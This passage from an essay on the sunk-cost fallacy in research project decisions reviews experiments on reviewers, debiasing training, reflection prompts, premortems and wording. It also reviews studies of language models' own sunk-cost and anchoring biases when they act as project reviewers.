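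There is better evidence that accountability changed what students read. Students who had chosen the trainee were less likely to favour positive reports if they expected to face the experts. This difference appeared mainly in the early stages. Later, students in general leaned more towards positive reports.

A lack of time doesn't explain the failed replication very well. The later team closely copied the conditions under which Simonson and Staw found their effect, so if people had enough time in the original study, they should have had enough in the replication.

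It is still worth asking a researcher to write down why she wants to continue. It takes an hour, and it gives a reviewer something specific to disagree with. But a lab shouldn't expect the exercise to make her stop.

### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read a project's entire log in minutes and has no career to protect, but it may not judge the project well. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran Staw's two-division scenario on OpenAI's o4-mini. After bad news, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if someone else had. After good news, it gave about $14 million in both cases. The bad-news result is the opposite of Staw's, but his experiment is famous, and descriptions of it may have been in the model's training data.

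The same model did worse as an adviser. When a vice-president proposed reinvesting in the division they had originally chosen, the model supported the plan in none of 500 cases after bad results. That looks excellent, except that it supported the plan in only 5.6% of cases after good results. Its rejections therefore contained almost no information. If it rejects 100% of plans to back a failing division and 94.4% of plans to back a recovering one, a rejection multiplies the odds that the division is failing by only

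1 / 0.944 = 1.06.

A test that included only failing projects would have made this adviser look perfect.

Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the investment after bad news. They report escalation in 99.2% of cases when the copies were equals, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. These figures need checking, because the average allocations reported for the two groups are inconsistent with the average for all cases combined.

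In a final test, the model played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over 20 years. The character had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce, and was paying a child's college tuition. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The test had no version without these pressures for comparison, and someone with those stock options might have a selfish reason to support the division anyway. Still, it would be unwise to ask a model to review a project while playing its founder.

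In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, for a sunk-cost effect. Bose used textbook and invented scenarios, with and without naming the effect, and gave the model different personalities. Mentioning past investment made no difference in nine of the 12 conditions and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points.

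However, the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A real reviewer has to judge the prospects herself from ambiguous results, and past spending may inflate her forecast, as it may have done in the airline study. Bose's result suggests that the model doesn't give sunk costs extra weight once it knows the forecast, but it can't show that the model's own forecast would be unbiased.

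Another of Bose's results is more worrying for project reviews. Bose showed the model a number and then asked it to estimate a quantity. The number had no effect when the quantity was a matter of general knowledge, but when Bose had invented the quantity, the model's estimate was close to the number. Bose notes that this may be sensible when there is nothing else to go on. The success rate of a new alignment method is also something the model can't look up. If the team's summary mentions a 40% chance of success, the model may return something near 40%, and the team may mistake this for independent confirmation. The team should ask for the model's estimate before giving its own.

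Neither study had a model review a real research project, and other models may behave differently. A lab could test its model on old projects that the model is unlikely to know about, including some that succeeded, and check whether it recommends continuing the successful ones more often. The lab could also submit the same project twice and change only the amount of money already spent. If the model's forecast rises with the spending, the model is showing a sunk-cost effect.

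### Whether to hide the money and time spent

Reviewers can be swayed by what has already been spent on a project without being attached to it. Most of Arkes and Blumer's students would have finished the plane even when it belonged to somebody else's company. This is an argument for not telling reviewers how much has been spent.

Hiding a project's history from a reviewer also hides evidence. In the previous section's worked example, if the lab hid the three missed milestones along with the costs, a reviewer might value continuing at 5.0 units instead of 1.5 and wrongly recommend it.

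The lab should therefore hide the money, the hours and any claim about how complete the project is, but keep the results. A reviewer could receive:

- the stopping condition that the team wrote before it started
- every result, including failed runs, next to the baseline
- the milestones the team missed and its explanation for each
- the estimated cost of finishing from today
- the best alternative, in the same detail

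The estimate of remaining time is awkward to check, because that usually means looking at how long earlier work took. Someone else can do this and give the reviewer only the corrected estimate. If the team says it needs two more months and its earlier tasks took twice as long as predicted, the reviewer sees an estimate of four months.

Once the reviewer has written down her recommendation, she can see the full record. If she then changes her mind, she should say which estimate changed and why. "They've already put in nine months" is not an acceptable reason, but "they've had nine months and never tuned the baseline" might be. This procedure is inferred from the experiments on sunk costs, so a lab should treat it as something to try. It is also of little use in a group of six people who all know when the project started.

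### Who should review an alignment project

A mentor often knows enough to tell a bug from a bad idea, so she should see the failed runs and the code as well as the summary. But she may have suggested the project, in which case she has her own earlier choice to defend. Even if she didn't, her connection to the researcher could lead her to escalate on the researcher's behalf, an effect Gunia and colleagues found.

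A grantmaker can judge what else the money could do, and should see the project's remaining cost and the alternative. She also needs an estimate of the project's chance of success from someone who can interpret the technical log, since she shouldn't have to do that herself. If she approved the original grant, she isn't a new decision-maker, so a colleague who wasn't involved in that decision could make the recommendation.

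A colleague who works on another research agenda is less likely to be attached to the project. She should get the test data and the baseline code, because she may find a simpler method that does just as well. But she may also believe that the whole approach is hopeless, and she might benefit if the lab moved the project's computing budget to her own work.

### How a reviewer can end a good project

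An outside reviewer can make the opposite mistake to the founder's and give up on a good project too readily, as the poker players did with good cards when somebody else had made the first investment. She may also know less about the research than the founder does.

A reviewer's lack of expertise matters most when she interprets failure. In the worked example, a reviewer who expects a good method to miss only 20% of its milestones, rather than half, would stop the project after one miss instead of three. She might expect this if she has read only published papers, which seldom mention the months when nothing worked. Before she sees the results, she and the researcher should each write down how often they expect a good method to fail. If their answers are far apart, they should resolve the difference before she looks at the results.

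A reviewer committed to a rival approach may start with a lower estimate of the method's chance of success. If she began at 30% instead of 50%, she might recommend stopping after one failed experiment. She could be sincere, and she might be right. The lab can ask her what result would change her mind, and whether the team could get it without much extra work. If no result would, her recommendation reflects her view of the whole research agenda and is little evidence about this particular project.

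A reviewer's haste is easier to fix. If she has only an hour, she may take a failed run at face value when a day's work would show that a bug caused it. She should be able to recommend one short experiment, like the extra month in the worked example, instead of choosing immediately between six more months and none.

A lab can also ask for a second opinion before stopping a project. Suppose 30 of 100 projects are worth continuing, and a reviewer judges each project correctly 80% of the time.

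| | Good projects stopped (of 30) | Bad projects stopped (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 6 | 56 |
| Two reviewers must agree to stop | 1.2 | 44.8 |

The second reviewer saves 4.8 good projects but lets 11.2 more bad ones continue. Ignoring the second reviewer's time, this is worthwhile if losing a good project is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as continuing a bad one. The calculation assumes the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If they discuss the project first or share doubts about its agenda, they will tend to stop the same good projects. Two copies of one AI model would probably have even more mistakes in common.

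Reviewers seldom find out that they have stopped a good project, because nobody finishes it. A large funder could check for this by funding a few rejected projects, chosen at random, to their next milestone. With the single reviewer in the table, only about one in ten rejected projects would be good, so a lab that runs five projects a year would learn very little this way. It would do better to keep each reviewer's written forecasts and compare them with the results of the projects that continue.

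## Training, prompts and reflection for the person deciding

When a lab can't hand a decision to somebody else, or a researcher works alone, the person deciding can try to think more clearly by learning about sunk costs, answering a set of questions or rewording the choice. Most of these methods take only a few minutes, but experiments on them have produced conflicting results or measured something other than whether people stop the right projects. The clearest result is that people escalate more when the wording presents continuing as action and stopping as inaction.

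### Changing the person or changing the choice

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, distinguish between changing how people think and changing how a choice is presented to them. They reserve the word "debiasing" for training, warnings and feedback on past decisions, which are meant to change how people think. A lab that teaches its staff about sunk costs is taking this approach. Choice architecture means rearranging the options or the information so that people pick the better option without extra effort, for example by leaving past spending out of a lab's project summaries.

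Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, 62 tested choice architecture, and six combined the two. Both approaches reduced every type of bias in the review, but no experiment compared them. The experiments on training, warnings and feedback were much smaller (232 participants on average, compared with 2,254), and only five of the 32 took place outside a laboratory or an online study. Fasolo and colleagues included only experiments from journals with above-average influence, which may have favoured positive results.

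Choice architecture is hard to apply to research projects because someone has to know which option is better before steering people towards it. If a lab ends every project automatically unless somebody objects, it will lose some good ones. The lab can still remove a distraction, such as the amount already spent, without favouring either continuing or stopping.

### Teaching the sunk-cost rule

In 1990 Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett reported some success in teaching people to ignore sunk costs. After a short lesson, people applied the rule more often than those who hadn't had the lesson, even to problems unlike the examples. Some weeks later, their accounts of their own everyday choices also fitted the rule better, although people may describe their choices as more sensible than they were.

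Later evidence is less favourable. Sabel and two co-authors reviewed 30 studies of training against biases and found only one that covered the sunk-cost fallacy. In that study, Aczel and colleagues tested a lecture explaining the bias and analogical training, in which people look for the same error in situations that seem unrelated. Neither reduced the sunk-cost fallacy. Aczel's team taught several biases together, which presumably left less time for each, so the result doesn't show that a lesson on sunk costs alone would fail.

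Studying economics may not help much either. Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, note that in Roth and colleagues' meta-analysis, an economics background made no significant difference to whether people used something they had already paid for. Many people with that background must have come across the sunk-cost rule in their studies.

A researcher who can define the sunk-cost effect may still be influenced by it. In most of the studies that Sabel compared, training videos were at least as good as educational computer games at teaching people to recognise biases. But the games were generally at least as good as the videos at reducing the biases, and sometimes better. Sabel suggests that this is because players make mistakes and learn from them.

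Training against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, may be more useful. Sabel found that games and videos usually reduced this kind of bias, often for weeks. Such training might reduce the skew that Schultze and colleagues found in ratings of expert reports. However, only two of the studies Sabel reviewed tested whether a game's benefit carried over to different business decisions. It did for confirmation bias, but not for another bias they tested.

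A warning at the moment of decision may work better than a lesson months earlier. In *Alleviating behavioral biases at job search*, Horvath (2022) had people play an online game in which they looked for a job and set the lowest wage they would accept. Their prospects stayed the same, so they should have kept that wage constant. Instead they lowered it as the search went on, which Horvath attributes to the search costs they had already paid. An on-screen message that warned them about this and suggested what to do stopped the decline.

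The warnings did not significantly raise what participants earned, and Horvath acknowledges that some people may have followed the advice without understanding it. Past costs also had an unusual effect, making people settle for a worse job instead of holding out. More importantly, Horvath could calculate the best strategy and put it in the message. A research team can remind itself to ignore the past nine months and still not know whether its method has a 5% or a 25% chance of working.

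### Prompts to reflect

Domeier and colleagues let 106 people try to win money with either a solution they had developed themselves or another that was more likely to win. Most used their own, and an exercise meant to encourage self-reflection had no effect on the choice.

If the researchers divided participants equally between two groups, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. But Domeier and colleagues also suggest that reflection might not help because people use their own solution to feel competent. They compare this to a student who is stuck on a paper and washes the dishes instead, because she can see that she is getting something done. A researcher might reflect carefully on her project and find that she still wants her own method to be the one that works.

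Bastian, Fredriks and Englis (2026), in *Breaking the Status-Quo*, had more success with a different exercise. Their 283 online participants made three business decisions, each with an option to keep things as they were. Beforehand, two groups read about status-quo bias, the tendency to resist change even when something better is available, and answered five prompts about times they had repeated an earlier choice without properly considering the alternatives. A control group described sketches of everyday scenes.

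| | Average number of status-quo choices (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| Read about the bias, then reflected | 0.56 |
| Reflected, then read about the bias | 0.70 |
| Control group | 0.90 |

These differences from the control group amount to about d = 0.44 and d = 0.24. The smaller one was significant only on a one-tailed test. Both intervention groups read about the bias and reflected, so the experiment can't show whether reflection added anything to the reading. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to change course. The researchers counted status-quo choices, so a participant who changed course for no good reason would still have made the exercise look more effective.

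The two experiments don't flatly contradict each other. Bastian and colleagues told people about a particular error and then gave them imaginary decisions in which they could make it. Domeier's participants had done real work and had money at stake, so their position was closer to a researcher's. A researcher who does use a prompt might do better with a question about a specific mistake than with a general instruction to reflect. For example, she could ask which bad results she has explained away in the past month, and whether she checked the good ones as carefully.

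She could also make two forecasts, basing the second on different considerations, and average them. Fasolo and colleagues describe this technique, which significantly improved accuracy in an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig. Suppose she first gives her method a 30% chance of working. She then assumes that this is wrong, thinks about why, and arrives at 16%. The average is 23%, just above the break-even point of 21% in the worked example. Continuing looked clearly right at 30%, but at 23% it is a close decision. Averaging won't correct her forecast if she is too optimistic both times.

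### Naming the alternative

Naming the alternative helped in Northcraft and Neale's work but did little for Boulding and colleagues' executives. Naming it might fail if people already know about the alternative and have other reasons to continue. Northcraft and Neale point out that people may persist because the social or psychological benefits, such as saving face, outweigh the financial cost. Naming another project wouldn't remove those benefits. But a review still needs something to compare the current project with, such as "Ana spends three months testing whether the detector's training data can improve a simpler classifier".

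### "Would I start this today?"

To avoid sunk-cost reasoning, a researcher can ask whether they would take the project on today, in its present state, over the best alternative. People are often told to ask only whether they would start the project today. Taken literally, this is bad advice because it ignores the work already done. A ten-month project may not be worth starting but still be worth finishing once only two months of work remain.

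Arkes and Blumer's airline study provides only indirect evidence about whether asking "Would I start this today?" improves decisions. Far more students said they would finish the plane than start it, but different students answered the two questions. To test the advice directly, an experimenter would have to ask people who had already invested whether they would start today, and see whether this improved their decisions.

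Imagining that she has inherited her own project can remind a researcher to leave out past spending, but it can't give her an outsider's opinion. She will probably still like the project and use the same optimistic forecast as before.

### Imagining failure in advance

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down the reasons. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested this with a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. The exercise reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its pros and cons. The researchers did not measure whether anyone went on to stop a failing project.

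Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. Suppose a premortem lowers every forecast by a third. A researcher who gave her method a 30% chance would now give it 20%, which is below the break-even point of 21%, so she would stop. If 30% was about right, she would be dropping a project worth continuing. To guard against this, she could also imagine that she has stopped and another team has made the method work, and then list reasons why they succeeded.

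A premortem is probably most useful before the work starts, because the team can turn its list of imagined reasons for failure into tests. If someone writes "the detector was only measuring the length of the text", the team can check for that in the first week. If someone writes "we kept changing the target", the team can set a fixed target in its stopping condition. The exercise would then help even if it had no lasting effect on anyone's confidence.

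### Mindfulness

Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade (2014) found that people were less prone to the sunk-cost effect after a short meditation focused on their breathing. They suggest that meditation draws attention to the present, so people think less about the past and future and have fewer negative feelings, which makes it easier to let go of a loss. *Wronging past rights*, a paper on sunk costs in moral judgement, cites both this study and Northcraft and Neale's as evidence that the bias can be reduced.

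To review a project, a researcher needs to think about its past results and future prospects. If she is upset about a failed experiment, feeling calmer might well help, and a few minutes of meditation beforehand would do little harm as long as she then goes through the results and makes her forecasts. But feeling ready to let go of the project is not evidence that it should end.

### Wording the question

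Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, argue that bad news makes people want to act, which favours continuing when continuing is described as action and stopping as inaction. In four experiments, people were more inclined to escalate their commitment under this wording than under the reverse, with an average effect of d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53).

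The effect is modest, close in size to the responsibility effect that Dhanda and colleagues found, but a team can easily change its wording. The figure is the gap between two opposite wordings, so a team that switches from slanted to neutral wording should expect a smaller change. APS's *Why Bad News Compels Us to Take Action* says the next step is to test the effect in everyday situations.

Feldman and Wong studied decisions after bad news, when doing nothing may feel irresponsible, so their result need not conflict with the preference for inaction that status-quo bias predicts. A research team whose detector has just failed a test can satisfy the urge to act by immediately starting another training run, whereas stopping may not feel like doing anything.

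A team could word its decision in any of these ways:

| Question | Continuing sounds like | Stopping sounds like |
|---|---|---|
| "Do we push ahead with the detector or leave it there?" | Action | Inaction |
| "Do we move to the new project or carry on as we are?" | Inaction | Action |
| "From Monday, do we retrain the detector or build the simpler classifier?" | Action | Action |

The last version is usually the best because it presents both options as actions and names the alternative. The second version should reduce escalation, but it could also encourage people to abandon projects too early.

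### Learning from one mistake

A researcher may also base her decision on the last project she got wrong. Nickel and colleagues asked 126 innovation managers to imagine reviewing a new airbag sensor. The managers first read about a mistake they had made with an earlier product. Some read that they had supported a brake sensor that failed, while others read that they had advised against one and a competitor had succeeded with a similar product.

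The airbag sensor was a poor prospect. All the managers were told that it needed another €3 million and was expected to earn €250,000 a year, half of what the company required. Those who had wrongly dropped the brake sensor were still more willing to fund the airbag sensor than those who had wrongly continued the earlier project, by 1.18 points on an 11-point scale (about d = 0.36).

In a second experiment, 176 managers decided for themselves whether to continue an earlier project, and Nickel and colleagues then told them they had chosen wrongly. Those who had dropped the project were again more willing to fund the next failing one than those who had continued, by 0.70 points. This result is weaker evidence, because managers who choose to drop a project may differ from those who choose to continue. Neither experiment included managers who had made no earlier mistake, so the difference could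 arise because wrongly dropping a project makes people persist, wrongly continuing one makes them cautious, or both.

The second experiment also shows how a sensible decision can come to look like a mistake. The company expected the earlier project to be worth $1.16 million if it continued, and could sell the technology for $1.10 million if it stopped. Continuing was slightly better on those figures, but every manager who continued learned that the project had failed. A manager who then becomes quicker to stop projects is correcting a decision that was reasonable when she made it.

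Even a real mistake may say little about a person's judgement. Suppose a researcher has stopped ten projects, and each had a 10% chance of being worth continuing. The chance that she stopped at least one good project is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%.

If she is far too hasty, so that each project had a 30% chance of being good, the chance that she made at least one such mistake is 97%. Learning that she did therefore multiplies the odds that she is too hasty by only 0.97/0.65, or about 1.5.

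Continuing a bad project is also easier to recognize as a mistake than dropping a good one, because the failure is usually obvious. Nickel and colleagues point out that people often learn they dropped a good project only when a competitor succeeds or the market changes. A researcher who relies on memory will therefore underestimate how often she stops too early, unless another team has a dramatic success with an idea she gave up, in which case she may overestimate it.

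Encouraging researchers to think about success could help one to move on from a project and lead another to hold out for a breakthrough. Molden and Hui (2011), in *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, found that people who focused on potential gains escalated less than those who focused on avoiding losses. But among the managers in Nickel and colleagues' study who had wrongly dropped a project, a strong focus on gains was associated with more escalation.

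Finding out which estimate was wrong is safer. If a researcher dropped a good method because it missed more than the 20% of milestones she expected, she can use a higher figure next time. If she dropped it because she overlooked a bug, she can add a check for that bug. If her estimates were reasonable and she was unlucky, she has no reason to treat the next project differently.
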